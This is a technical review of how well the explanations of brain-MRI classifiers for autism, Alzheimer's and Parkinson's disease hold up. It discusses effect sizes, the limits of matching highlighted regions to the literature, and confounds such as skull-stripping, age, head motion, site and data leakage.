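| Caudate nucleus | Volume | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Precuneus | Thickness | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Thalamus | Volume | 0.00 (not significant) |

Overall cortical thickness was greater in autistic people (effect size 0.41), but that does not point to any particular region. The single region that differed most was the entorhinal cortex, which is thinner in a randomly chosen autistic person than in a randomly chosen non-autistic person about 56% of the time. For amygdala volume, the figure is 52%. No region differed significantly in surface area.

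Smaller studies had led van Rooij and colleagues to expect a larger amygdala and hippocampus in autistic people, but they found a slightly smaller amygdala and no significant difference in the hippocampus. Even with more than 3,000 scans, their study could reliably detect only effect sizes above about 0.11, so the amygdala result is near its detection limit. Of the 49 groups they pooled, 43 had fewer than 100 people, and samples that small tend to produce exaggerated or contradictory results.

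A reference map for autism would also have to specify an age. The differences in cortical thickness were largest around adolescence, so a map based on teenagers would not suit a model trained on adults. *ENIGMA and global neuroscience*, a review of the consortium's work, reports that autism differs from most of the disorders it covers because the direction of the differences varies by region and age. Left-right asymmetry did not provide a stronger signal. *Altered structural brain asymmetry in autism spectrum disorder* compared 1,774 autistic people with 1,809 others, and its largest effect size was −0.13.

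The ENIGMA results are also a poor independent reference for most autism classifiers, because 33 of the 49 groups came from ABIDE, the collection those classifiers are trained on.

### Connectivity findings that failed to repeat, and some that did

Most attention-based autism models use resting-state functional MRI, so connectivity studies are the fairer comparison. King, Prigge and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability and reproducibility of functional connectivity in autism*, tested whether differences reported in earlier work could be reproduced. They applied eight kinds of connectivity analysis to scans of 1,402 people from ABIDE, after excluding another 824 for head motion or other scan problems. They repeated the analyses on a separate group of 52 autistic and 38 non-autistic males in Utah, who had much longer scans.

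King and colleagues analyzed both releases of ABIDE. In the first (693 people), connectivity was lower in autistic people across much of the brain. In the second (709 people), few pairs of regions differed in connectivity. In the Utah group, no pair differed after correction for multiple comparisons. They concluded that no method gave reproducible results across sites and datasets.

The Utah result is weak evidence, since a group of 90 can reliably detect only effect sizes of about 0.6 or more. The gap between the two ABIDE releases is more worrying. However, connectivity between mirror-image regions of the two hemispheres was lower in both releases, although not at every site. Nearly all the features that differed in Utah before correction differed in the same direction as in ABIDE.

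Other large studies report more agreement. *Connectome-wide Mega-analysis Reveals Robust Patterns of Atypical Functional Connectivity in Autism* (2023) combined ABIDE with scans from LEAP, a European autism project. According to Radboudumc (2023), the Dutch medical centre where some of the researchers work, the results held separately in two independent samples and did not depend on medication, ADHD or the choice of preprocessing. *Patients with autism spectrum disorders display reproducible functional connectivity alterations* (Holiga, Hipp and colleagues, 2019) also reports reproducible differences.

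A study from June 2026 suggests how both sets of results could be right. Ilioska, Oldehinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale heterogeneity of atypical functional connectivity in autism*, examined individuals instead of group averages. They used scans of 796 autistic and 1,028 non-autistic people from 32 sites, with the brain divided into 390 regions and 75,855 connections. For each connection, they estimated the strength to expect in a non-autistic person of the same age, sex and head motion. They then calculated how far each participant departed from it:

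z = (observed strength − expected strength) / expected standard deviation.

A connection counted as extreme if its z was above 2.3 or below −2.3. Autistic people did not have a greater number of extreme connections than others, and no single connection was extreme in more than 3.4% of either group. But in autistic people, the extreme connections converged more often on the same regions. Unusually weak connections clustered in sensorimotor, visual and prefrontal areas, the anterior insula, the temporal pole and the amygdala. Unusually strong ones clustered in the medial prefrontal cortex, superior frontal cortex, cingulate cortex, inferior parietal lobule and deep structures.

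Ilioska and colleagues found that, at any given region, at most 12.8% of people had 20 or more extreme connections. If different autistic people have different atypical connections, the average from a sample of a few hundred will depend on who took part.

### What the models highlight

Three teams recently trained models on ABIDE functional MRI, and each reports that its list of important brain areas agrees with earlier research.

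| Model | People | Accuracy | Source of the ranking | Areas highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDFormer (Izadi and Safayani) | 1,009 | 74.6% | Pooling scores and attention weights for three autistic participants | Sensorimotor, default mode and limbic networks |
| Hypergraph transformer (Feng and colleagues) | 871 | 77.6% | Average attention weights | Connections within the sensorimotor network |
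| Same hypergraph transformer | 871 | 77.6% | t-test on regions | Left precuneus, right gyrus rectus, right middle temporal gyrus, left medial superior frontal gyrus, right inferior parietal cortex and five others |
| BLEG (Dong and colleagues) | 618 | 72.2% | Average internal representations | Precuneus and amygdala on both sides, inferior parietal cortex, medial orbitofrontal cortex, Heschl's gyrus, anterior cingulate, parahippocampal gyrus |

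Izadi and Safayani used attention weights only to see which networks contributed to the regions that their pooling scores had selected. This gave eight of the 36 possible kinds of link within and between eight networks. All eight involved the sensorimotor or default mode network, including links between the two. The evidence comes from three autistic participants, with no matching results for non-autistic people, so the same regions could rank high in everyone.

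Feng and colleagues averaged attention over groups of people, which is a sounder basis. They found high attention within the sensorimotor network and cited the 2023 mega-analysis, which had found weaker connectivity there. But none of the five regions they name from their t-test on regions belongs to that network. The same model therefore produced two different accounts of what matters in autism, and Feng and colleagues found support in the literature for both.

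A t-test also identified individual attention weights that differed between the groups at p < 0.01, including one for a connection between the left anterior cingulate and the right inferior parietal cortex. An attention table for 90 regions has 8,100 entries, so about 81 would pass that threshold by chance.

The region lists overlap little. Of the five regions that Feng and colleagues name, the left precuneus is also on BLEG's list, and the right inferior parietal cortex may be, but Dong and colleagues do not say which side they mean. If both models used the same 90 regions, five regions chosen at random would include at least one from BLEG's top ten 45% of the time and at least two 9% of the time. None of the five is in HOI-Brain's top ten for autism. The clearest agreement is on the sensorimotor network, between two models whose developers looked at attention between networks, but those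 models were trained on data from many of the same people.

*Extracting Interpretable Brain Biomarkers from Deep Learning Models Trained on rs-fMRI Data*, a study from Tübingen, began by testing the faithfulness of several attribution methods applied to METAFormer, a model the researchers had trained to recognise autism. They scored each method on infidelity, which measures how accurately its explanation predicts the effect of large changes to the input, and sensitivity, which measures how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

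They judged DeepLIFT to have the best balance. This method compares the model's output for a scan x with its output for a fixed baseline input b and divides the difference among the inputs:

C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = f(x) − f(b),

where Cᵢ is the contribution of input i. The results depended on the baseline, and they recommend setting every input to −1. If the inputs are correlations, that baseline describes an impossible brain. When region A's signal is the exact opposite of B's, and B's is the exact opposite of C's, A and C must rise and fall together, so all three correlations cannot be −1. The contributions would then explain how a person's scan differs from one that nobody could have. The average connectivity of non-autistic people would be a more natural baseline, though it might score worse on the two measures.

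The Tübingen researchers report that the important regions were consistent with the literature, but they do not name the regions in their summary. Their measures are still a better reason to trust an explanation than agreement with earlier papers, especially for autism.

### Why almost any list finds support

For autism, a match with published findings is uninformative, because even a wrong list of regions would very probably match. The ENIGMA study alone found significant differences in about half of its 41 regions, and the regions where extreme connections converged in the 2026 study add most of the rest. *Behavioural profiling of autism connectivity abnormalities* reports five further clusters, covering parts of the frontal, cingulate, temporal, occipital and sensorimotor cortex and the cerebellum.

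By a rough count, these three studies implicate 36 of the 41 regions. A random list of ten regions would include 8.8 of the 36 on average, and at least nine of them 65% of the time. Even if a correct ranking always had at least nine matches, finding that many would multiply the odds that a ranking is correct by at most 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5.

The precuneus is one of the five regions that the three studies leave out, but Feng and colleagues and Dong and colleagues both list it, and each team cites a paper to support it. Those papers may be right, because a region can have unusual activity without unusual thickness. Still, this example shows that researchers can find a supporting paper even for a region missing from three broad studies.

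Some of the citations also fit poorly. Feng and colleagues found that connections with the right middle frontal and middle temporal gyri were missing in autistic people, and say this validates the conclusions of an earlier study, but that study was about psychosis. To support the precuneus and gyrus rectus, they cite a study of brain activity in autistic children and teenagers who were thinking about other people's mental states, whereas their own model used scans of people at rest.

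Findings on the amygdala in autism conflict, so a researcher can choose which to cite. Dong and colleagues cite work on atypical amygdala activation to support the region's place on BLEG's list. Ilioska and colleagues also list the amygdala among the regions where unusually weak connections converge. However, PsyPost's *Large-scale neuroimaging study finds no evidence of atypical amygdala connectivity in autism* describes a preregistered study that found no reliable difference in the amygdala's connectivity. A researcher whose model ranked the amygdala low could cite that study instead.

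The problem also affects models that use structural scans. Garcia and Kelly trained two convolutional networks on ABIDE and made guided Grad-CAM heatmaps. They report that the highlighted regions, including a language network on the left side of the brain, were highly consistent with the literature. To rank the regions, they marked every point above the median of a person's heatmap as important and scored each region by how much of it was marked. This rule can mark up to half of the scan however little the model used those points, so a long list of matches was likely.

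### Networks instead of regions

Defenders of these comparisons can argue that single regions are the wrong unit to compare. Autistic people may differ in which connections are unusual but share changes in the same large networks, as the 2026 study suggests. On this view, the sensorimotor findings from ASDFormer and the hypergraph transformer matter more than the disagreement about the precuneus or amygdala.

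Structural research gives some support to this argument. *Gray matter covariations in autism* tested two patterns of grey matter volume, previously identified in LEAP, in 781 autistic and 927 non-autistic people from 37 ENIGMA sites. Both patterns again differed between the groups. The researchers fixed the patterns before looking at the ENIGMA data, so they could not adjust them to fit.

But matching a network is an even easier test to pass than matching a region. Ilioska and colleagues divided the brain into ten networks, and each had at least one type of connection that was more often atypical in autistic people. A model that highlights any of these networks will therefore match their results.

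The direction of the change is harder to match by accident. Ilioska and colleagues found that unusually weak connections converged on the sensorimotor network and unusually strong ones on the default mode network. The sensorimotor finding agrees with the 2023 mega-analysis, but the evidence for the default mode network is mixed, because King and colleagues found mostly weaker connectivity within it in the combined ABIDE data. The two findings may be compatible, since average connectivity can fall while a few people have extremely strong connections, but they do not give a clear direction for a model to match.

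Attention weights have no sign, so neither ASDFormer's ranking nor the hypergraph transformer's can show whether the model treats weak sensorimotor connectivity as evidence of autism. A researcher could test this by lowering the sensorimotor correlations in scans of non-autistic people by a realistic amount and checking whether the predicted probability of autism rises. Making the same change in other networks of similar size would show whether the effect is specific to the sensorimotor network.

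### Held-out sites, subgroups and symptoms

A ranking that reflects autism should also appear at sites left out of the model's training. In *PIME*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested accuracy in this way, training their model on all but one of the ABIDE sites, testing it on the remaining one and repeating this for every site. Accuracy averaged 72.5%, with a standard deviation of 5.1 percentage points. BrainNetTF, an earlier transformer, reached 71.4% in the same test, about what Feng and colleagues measured for it with a random split of ABIDE.

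Classifiers can perform worse on scans from outside the collection they were trained on. Garcia and Kelly describe an international challenge in which teams submitted 589 models trained on scans of more than 2,000 people. The organisers combined the ten best, and the combined model was less accurate at a new site than on unseen people from a site included in its training data.

Researchers rarely apply such tests to the rankings themselves. Zhang and colleagues checked whether their explanations stayed the same under a different atlas, but they used Alzheimer's scans. Garcia and Kelly compared regions across groups. They held out 65 people from separate sites for testing, added a second test group of 270 people with additional diagnoses, and report that the regions replicated well. The group of 65 was small, though, and a classifier that always answered "not autistic" would have been right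 for 60% of it.

In a stricter version, the researcher would train one model on the first ABIDE release and another on the second, then count how many of their top ten regions match. King and colleagues found such different group differences in the two releases that agreement would be unexpected and therefore informative. The researcher would also need models trained on shuffled diagnoses for comparison. Using only LEAP results for the reference map would avoid comparing ABIDE with itself.

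Each subgroup needs its own region ranking and reference map. Only 14% of the autistic people in the ENIGMA study were female, and most participants had no intellectual disability, so the overall average mainly describes males without intellectual disability. Age is the easiest place to start, because van Rooij and colleagues found that the differences in cortical thickness between autistic and non-autistic people vary with age. If a model's ranking for adolescents matched the adolescent map better than the adult one, citation matching could not easily explain the result. Researchers would have to choose the age groups in advance.

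The remaining test is whether the highlighted connections are related to autistic traits. Ilioska and colleagues tried to predict scores on the Social Responsiveness Scale, a questionnaire about social behaviour, from how unusual each autistic person's connectivity was. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.29 for individual connections, 0.10 for regions and 0.18 for networks, which correspond to about 8%, 1% and 3% of the variation in scores. Individual connections predicted scores best, which is some evidence against the view that networks are the right level of analysis. Their significant results did not include scores from the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, in which a clinician rates the person's behaviour directly.

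For a classifier, the equivalent test would measure whether a region contributes more to the prediction in autistic people with stronger traits than in those with weaker ones. Comparing only autistic people removes any difference between the diagnostic groups, but researchers would still have to account for head motion and site. Detecting a correlation of 0.17 reliably takes about 270 people. The test set for ASDFormer, a fifth of 1,009 scans, contains only about 100 autistic people, so researchers would need to combine results from several test sets, each scored by a model that had not trained on it.

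## Why agreement with known anatomy can mislead

A good null model and a precise reference map, which autism lacks, guard against agreement by chance. But a model can still highlight the right regions for reasons that have little to do with the disease. Preprocessing may have altered the images in those regions. The patients may be older than the controls, or move more in the scanner. The test set may include people whose scans were used in training, or the developers may have built the expected regions into the model. Even a perfectly faithful attribution map can mislead in these ways.

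### Skull-stripping and the outline of the brain

Before training, researchers usually run software that blacks out everything in each scan except the brain. This step, called skull-stripping, leaves a sharp edge between the brain and the black background. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, tested whether classifiers learn from that edge.

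One study used 990 ADNI scans of 159 people with Alzheimer's disease and 990 of 201 healthy people. The groups were matched for age and sex, and every scan was aligned to a template. All of a person's scans stayed in the same part of the data, so no test participant appeared in training.

They then made eight versions of each scan, four of the whole head and four of the stripped brain. In each set, one version kept the normal shades of grey and the other three were black and white, with every point above a brightness threshold turned white. On stripped scans, the lowest threshold left little more than a silhouette of the brain. The middle one also showed the ventricles, and the highest showed features of the hippocampus. The researchers trained a small convolutional network on each version up to 30 times, with ten divisions of the data and three random starting points.

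| Version of the scan | Accuracy, whole head | Accuracy, skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, lowest threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, middle threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, highest threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% |

The standard deviation between runs was about four to five points, so small differences in the table mean little. But skull-stripping raised accuracy on normal scans by more than ten points, and then removing all contrast between grey and white matter lowered it by at most 3.5 points. A network given little more than a silhouette was right 78% of the time.

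Tinauer and colleagues also drew heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, and most of the relevance lay along the edge of the tissue. Maps from the silhouette network had a correlation of 0.58 with maps from the network trained on normal stripped scans, and 0.13 with maps from the network trained on whole heads. The heatmaps alone would be weak evidence because this method tends to favour strong edges. The accuracy figures are better evidence because they come from changing the input and do not depend on an explanation method.

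The result matters for the anatomical check because the cortex is the brain's outermost layer, so an atlas assigns importance on the brain's outline to the cortical region beneath it. If a model relies on the outline beside the temporal lobe, temporal cortex will rank high, and a researcher will find it on the Alzheimer's reference map.

It is less clear whether the outline is an artefact. Tinauer and colleagues compare their networks to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues. The networks may instead have detected real atrophy. In Alzheimer's disease, the cortex thins and the gaps between its folds widen, and aligning a scan to a template removes only part of this change. The whole-head column supports this reading. Networks reached 78% at the highest threshold without skull-stripping, so much of the useful shape information is in the scan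 itself.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The software may misplace the brain's edge where the fluid-filled gap under the skull is wide, and this gap tends to be wider in patients. A model could learn those errors and then fail at a hospital that uses different software. Researchers could test for this by skull-stripping the test scans with another program, or by applying the same mask to every aligned scan. If accuracy held, the signal would come from the brain.

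The study may overstate the ten-point gap because the researchers tuned the size of their network on normal stripped scans. The main results also come from ADNI alone, and each test set contained only about 54 people.

### Age

Ageing and Alzheimer's disease shrink many of the same brain structures, so a model that mostly measures age can produce a convincing map of the disease. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* trained networks only to estimate age, using scans of adults aged 18 to 82 without cognitive impairment or a previous stroke. It then compared 1,855 people's heatmaps with separate measurements of their brains.

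The heatmaps assigned more evidence of old age to the right lateral ventricle in people whose ventricle was larger (a correlation of 0.69). In every deep structure measured, including the hippocampus and amygdala, a smaller volume went with more evidence of old age. Thinner cortex also went with more evidence of old age in 42 of 68 cortical regions, most strongly in the right inferior parietal cortex (−0.44). The networks were never given a diagnosis, yet a researcher could easily match their maps to the Alzheimer's literature.

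Functional scans have the same problem. *Age Sensitive Hippocampal Functional Connectivity* (2025) describes a network that estimates age from the connectivity of the hippocampus. The network's map highlighted the precuneus, posterior cingulate and parahippocampal cortex, which would all also be expected on a connectivity map of Alzheimer's disease.

Age becomes a confound when the patients are older than the healthy volunteers. If patients were five years older on average, the normal shrinkage that Ledig and colleagues measured would make their hippocampi about 5.5% smaller even without disease. That is a third of the difference in size between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people.

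Matching the average age may not be enough. *Fine-grained age-matching improves atrophy-based detection of mild cognitive impairment* notes that a reference group with a wide age range makes atrophy look too severe in the oldest patients and too mild in the youngest. Comparing patients only with people within five years of their own age substantially improved detection.

Some researchers try to separate age from disease inside the model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Disease, Covariates, and Individual Variability*, note that age is associated with the brightness of the temporal lobe in healthy ADNI participants. Their model divides its representation of each scan into three parts. One predicts the diagnosis, one must be similar for people of similar age, sex and site, and one holds the remaining individual variation. They report better accuracy than competing methods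 and cite the agreement between their heatmaps and the clinical literature. That agreement is weak evidence that the model has separated disease from age, because a heatmap driven by age would agree with much of the same literature.

Even perfect matching leaves a problem, because Alzheimer's disease makes a brain look older than it is. *Robust brain age estimation from structural MRI with contrastive learning* (2025) used the gap between a person's estimated and actual age to detect disease-related ageing, with an AUC of 0.82 in ADNI and 0.73 in OASIS-3, another public collection. A diagnostic model could reach similar figures by measuring how old a brain looks. Its map would be faithful and match the reference, even if the model had learned nothing specific to Alzheimer's disease.

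### Head motion

Head motion mainly affects functional MRI, where it changes the measured connectivity between regions. It does not affect the whole brain equally. When a head rotates by a small angle θ, a point at distance r from the axis moves by

d = θr,

with θ in radians. A rotation of half a degree moves a point 100 millimetres from the axis by about 0.87 millimetres, but a point 20 millimetres away by only 0.17. Spisák, Jakab and colleagues (2014), in *Voxel-Wise Motion Artifacts in Population-Level Whole-Brain Connectivity Analysis*, suggest this as a reason why motion artefacts are localised. If one group moves more than the other, these local artefacts can look like regional effects of a disease.

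Diagnostic groups often differ in how much they move during scanning. *Extracting interpretable signatures of whole-brain dynamics through systematic comparison* reports that people with a diagnosis generally moved more than controls in both datasets it examined. In ABIDE, motion was also associated with how much the signal varied across the whole brain.

Head motion typically strengthens the correlation between nearby regions and weakens it between distant ones. The front and back of the default mode network are far apart, so motion can produce the kind of weak connectivity that King and colleagues found there in autistic people. They excluded people who moved too much, so motion may not explain their result, but a model that learned only to detect motion could still match it.

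A plain correlation between a model's output and head motion does not show that motion drives the model. If autistic people move more, the output of any accurate autism classifier will correlate with motion. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, offers a test that allows for this:

1. Estimate how motion depends on diagnosis.
2. Shuffle the motion values between people many times, in a way that preserves that dependence.
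3. Calculate R² between motion and the model's output, for the real motion values and for each shuffled set.
4. Take the p-value as the share of shuffled sets with an R² at least as large as the real one.

A small p-value means that the output contains information about motion beyond what the diagnosis accounts for. Spisak applied the test to models trained on functional connectivity from 1,865 people, including 866 from ABIDE. It revealed previously unreported confounders, and in several cases the bias remained after standard corrections. Testing the finished model is therefore more reassuring than a statement that researchers "controlled for motion".

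Motion can also distort results for individuals. *Brain–phenotype models fail for individuals who defy sample stereotypes* found that people's head motion correlated with how often connectivity models misclassified them.

Some autism findings do hold up under careful checks. *Atypical functional connectome hierarchy in autism* added head motion to its statistical model, repeated the analysis on the half of the autistic group that moved least and a matched half of the controls, and tested whether unusual connectivity increased with motion. None of the three checks showed a noticeable effect of motion. Classifier developers could run the second check with little extra work by recalculating their region ranking on low-motion participants.

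### Scanner and site

Scanners differ in contrast, sharpness and distortion. *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement* describes software that makes scans from different machines look alike. A model's age estimates were off by an average of 4.08 years before this step and about 2.8 to 3.0 years after it.

A site effect can also look like anatomy. If one scanner gives weaker contrast between grey and white matter, software may place the inner boundary of the cortex differently and so report a different cortical thickness. If most patients were scanned on that machine, a model could use the difference to identify patients, and its map would highlight real cortical regions. In Camacho and colleagues' Parkinson's data, guessing the more common label at each study would have been right for 83% of people, which shows how much a model could gain from site differences.

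### Comparing the model with one trained on the confound

Researchers who suspect a particular shortcut can train a second model to predict it and compare the two rankings. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, turned this idea into a tool called OSCAR, which uses three models:

- **T**, the disease classifier under test.
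- **S**, a model trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as sex.
- **B**, a disease classifier trained on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced between patients and healthy people.

For each model and each test scan, OSCAR ranks the regions by average importance. It then takes the median rank of each region over all scans, which gives one ranking per model. T and S may agree only because every model highlights certain parts of a brain scan, so OSCAR calculates a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that B explains:

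ρ(T, S given B) = (ρTS − ρTB ρSB) / √((1 − ρTB²)(1 − ρSB²)).

Suppose T and S correlate at 0.8. If both correlate at 0.9 with B, their partial correlation is about −0.05, so the balanced model accounts for all of their agreement. If they correlate with B at only 0.5 and 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.76, which suggests that T relies on features related to the attribute.

Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on ADNI by training a classifier on extremely imbalanced data, with 174 healthy women but only 4 healthy men, and 140 men with Alzheimer's disease but only 2 women with it. With Grad-CAM maps and an atlas of 95 regions, the partial correlation was 0.89. It fell as they made the training data more balanced.

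A simple model could predict sex from the classifier's internal features with an AUC of 0.79, but it could also do so from the balanced classifier's features, with an AUC of 0.76. Finding information about sex, age or site in a model's features therefore does not show that its diagnoses depend on that information.

OSCAR's p-values come from shuffling regions as if they were independent, so they probably overstate the significance. The evidence that its results are stable across random seeds comes from photographs of faces, not brain scans. OSCAR handles only attributes with two values, so researchers would have to split age into young and old. It can also find only the shortcuts they think to test. Since it needs only a ranking of regions for each scan, it should also work with attention scores.

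### The same person in training and test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. In brain imaging, it often happens when researchers cut each scan into two-dimensional slices, shuffle all participants' slices together and then split them into training and test sets. Slices from one brain end up in both sets, so the model can recognise the person instead of the disease.

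*Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* tested three networks on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's data. Dividing the data by slice instead of by person raised accuracy by 40–55% on small datasets and by 25–45% on larger ones, including ADNI and PPMI. The researchers then gave every person a random diagnosis, so there was nothing to learn about disease. The networks still reached 95% accuracy when the slices were divided at random, compared with 50% when the data was divided by person.

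A heatmap from a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses could only show the features the network uses to recognise individuals. The ventricles and cortical folds vary greatly between people, so the map might well highlight them and appear to match the anatomy of Alzheimer's disease.

The problem is widespread. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* reviewed 44 studies and found that only two met all three of its criteria for credible results. Menezes and colleagues found that about 31% of the studies they reviewed used slices or patches, and that the studies that fed these to convolutional networks rarely reported splitting the data by person.

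Leakage does not explain every very high accuracy, though. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer’s Disease* describes an attempt to replicate a functional MRI classifier with a reported accuracy of up to 99.99%. Accuracy rose sharply when the replicators divided the data by slice, but the median was still only 84%. An accuracy near 99% on slices, such as the one Slimi and colleagues reported, is a reason to check how researchers divided the data, but it does not prove leakage.

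### Models that receive the anatomy in advance

Some developers build medical knowledge into the model. This may improve its diagnoses, but it makes agreement with the same knowledge circular.

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD-Diag-Net*, did this for Parkinson's disease. They sorted the 48 regions of an atlas by their association with the disease, drawing on clinical expertise and earlier research. Strongly associated regions got a weight of 1, possibly associated ones 0.01 and the rest 0.001. The model calculates a weighted average

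x̄ = Σᵣ wᵣxᵣ / Σᵣ wᵣ,

where xᵣ is the average brightness of region r and wᵣ is its weight. If ten regions had a weight of 1 and the other 38 had 0.001, those 38 together would contribute less than 0.4% of the total weight. Any ranking taken from this part of the model would return the developers' own list.

Another part of the model estimates how old the Parkinson's-related regions look. No true value exists for this, so Shao and colleagues trained the model to make the estimate exceed the person's actual age by at least 9.5 years in patients and by no more than 4.5 years in everyone else. Because the model was trained to produce this gap between the groups, the gap is not evidence that the disease ages those regions.

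The argument for such priors is that brain datasets are small and contain many accidental patterns, so directing a model to relevant regions may help it work on new patients. Shao and colleagues' results support this. On scans from new sources, their model was 86.1% accurate, compared with 70.8% without the region weights and 66.1% for the best competing model.

Two details weaken this support. First, all 188 Parkinson's scans in the new test came from one hospital and all 200 other scans came from public collections, so a model could separate the groups by their source. The prior contributes the weighted average brightness and its spread, and brightness depends on the scanner as well as the tissue. Second, the prior has 48 regions, the same number as the cortical part of the atlas, so it probably leaves out the putamen and substantia nigra. A prior without these main sites of the disease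 seems unlikely to have added 15 points by directing the model to the right anatomy. But the competing models were tested on the same scans, so differences in source did not make the test easy for every model.

Developers can also initialise attention from a brain segmentation, so that each position attends to chosen structures before training begins. If the dataset is small, training may change this pattern very little. Researchers should compare the final attention map with the initial one and count only the change as something the model learned. The same concern applies to the Parkinson's model that received masks of five deep structures.

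Lteif, Sreerama and colleagues (2023), in *Disease-driven domain generalization for neuroimaging-based assessment of Alzheimer’s disease*, took the expected regions from a model instead of from textbooks. They trained a baseline model to separate normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease, and calculated an average importance map for each diagnosis from its correct predictions. They then trained a second model to minimise

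total loss = classification error + λ × (distance between its attention and those maps),

where λ sets how strongly the maps count. They trained both models on 4,647 people from one American collection and tested them on three other groups. The third column below shows the accuracy of always predicting the largest diagnostic group.

| Test group | People | Largest group | Baseline | With aligned attention |
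|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 1,821 | 53.3% | 42.7% | 42.9% |
| AIBL (Australia) | 661 | 72.6% | 66.1% | 73.4% |
| Framingham Heart Study | 304 | 69.7% | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Average of the three | | | 52.3% | 55.1% |

Almost all the gain came from AIBL, where the aligned model barely beat a rule that calls everyone healthy. The result looks slightly better on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for unequal group sizes and is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. It rose from 0.34 to 0.40 in AIBL and from 0.25 to 0.27 on average. Both models started from a network pretrained on chest scans. Without that pretraining, alignment lowered average accuracy from 46.1% to 42.8%.

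The baseline's internal features grouped people by the study they came from, and alignment reduced this grouping. But if the baseline relied on a shortcut, its importance maps would include that shortcut, and alignment would pass it on to the second model.

Lteif and colleagues also compared attention with brain tissue from 23 people who died within a year of a scan. Their model's attention in the hippocampus and parahippocampal area rose with the severity of Alzheimer's damage there. This evidence is less circular because everyone with the same diagnosis had the same target map, so the map alone could not make attention follow differences between them. But with 23 people, a correlation must reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant, and they tested many combinations of region and type of damage.

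### Does guiding the explanation change the model?

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether this kind of guidance changes what a model relies on or only how its explanations look. They used small images of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted a shortcut in the training images: a coloured square, a type of background or a colour tint that usually indicated the right answer. In the test images, the shortcut was random.

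They compared two ways of using the garment's outline. The first, which Lteif and colleagues used, adds a penalty to the training loss when the explanation does not fit the outline. The second changes the training images, for example by adding copies that show only the garment.

The penalties raised the share of importance inside the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on the test images by at most 1.6 points. Training on garments alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the models rely more on the garment, but improved the explanations less. Neither approach reliably made the explanations more faithful. In one case, combining the methods made the model more accurate and the explanation more plausible but less faithful. The researchers think the explanation had shifted toward the garment more than the model had.

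Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. If developers train a classifier to agree with known anatomy, that agreement no longer shows whether the classifier relies on that anatomy.

The images were synthetic, so the size of the effect may differ for brain scans. The type of shortcut probably matters too. Removing the background worked well against the square, which occupied a separate part of the image, but poorly against the colour tint, which covered the whole image. Scanner differences also tend to affect the whole image, so restricting a model to the expected regions may not stop it from using them.

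### Choosing which map to publish

Researchers can also produce agreement by choosing among maps. A trained network offers several layers and explanation methods, and each new random seed gives another network. Suppose the reference map covers 18 of 90 regions, so that a random top ten contains at least four of them 11% of the time. With 12 independent random maps, the chance that at least one does this well is

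1 − (1 − 0.11)¹² ≈ 75%.

Maps from the same network resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower but still well above 11%. A reader who sees only the best map cannot tell how many the researchers tried.

A researcher can honestly favour maps that match known anatomy. If a map is centred on the edge of the skull, the researcher will reasonably suspect a mistake and try another layer, but will probably not look for a mistake in a map centred on the hippocampus. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* warns of this confirmation bias and reports results for the whole brain instead of selected regions.

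Choosing a map by a rule that ignores anatomy avoids most of the problem. Tinauer and colleagues drew their heatmaps from the training run with the best validation accuracy. *AdaptAD* averaged its maps over three seeds, which is better still, but it included only participants whom the model had classified correctly. It also gave the model only the MRI images, without the separate measurements of brain structure that the model can also use. Both choices are defensible, but the maps do not show what the model relied on when it was wrong or when it had all its inputs.

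## How to investigate missing and unsupported regions

A ranking can differ from the reference map in two ways. A missing region is in the map but has a low score, while an unsupported region has a high score but isn't in the map. Either mismatch can have several causes, which a few fairly quick experiments can usually narrow down.

### Why an expected region may be missing

A common and harmless cause is a correlated neighbour. Suppose the hippocampus has an effect size of 1.5, a nearby temporal region has an effect size of 1.2, and their volumes correlate at 0.8 within each group. If researchers scale both volumes to the same spread, the best linear classifier weights them in these proportions:

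- hippocampus: 1.5 − 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.54
- temporal region: 1.2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0

The temporal region gets no weight because its volume adds no information about the diagnosis beyond what the hippocampal volume provides. On its own, the temporal volume would still classify about 73% of people correctly if the groups were the same size. If the two volumes were slightly more correlated, the temporal region's weight would turn negative, and shrinkage there would count as evidence of health.

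A region can also be missing because the scan does not show the change, as with the substantia nigra on ordinary MRI, or because the region is still intact at the patients' stage of disease. The model may also have failed to learn a signal that is present in the scans, for example because it had too few training scans.

Researchers should start by masking the region in the trained model. If the output changes clearly, the model uses the region and the ranking is wrong. If it barely changes, two further experiments help identify the cause.

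| Cause | Model trained on the region alone | Model retrained without the region's neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| The model relies on a neighbour | Beats chance | Accuracy holds and the region moves up the ranking |
| The scan or disease stage hides the change | Stays near chance | The region stays low |
| The model failed to learn the signal | Beats chance | Accuracy falls and the region stays low |

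To tell whether scan type or disease stage explains a missing region, researchers can repeat the single-region test on patients with more advanced disease, or on another type of scan from the same people. To confirm that the model failed to learn from the region, they can combine the region's measurement with the model's output in a logistic regression. If this improves predictions for people outside the training set, the region contains information that the model missed.

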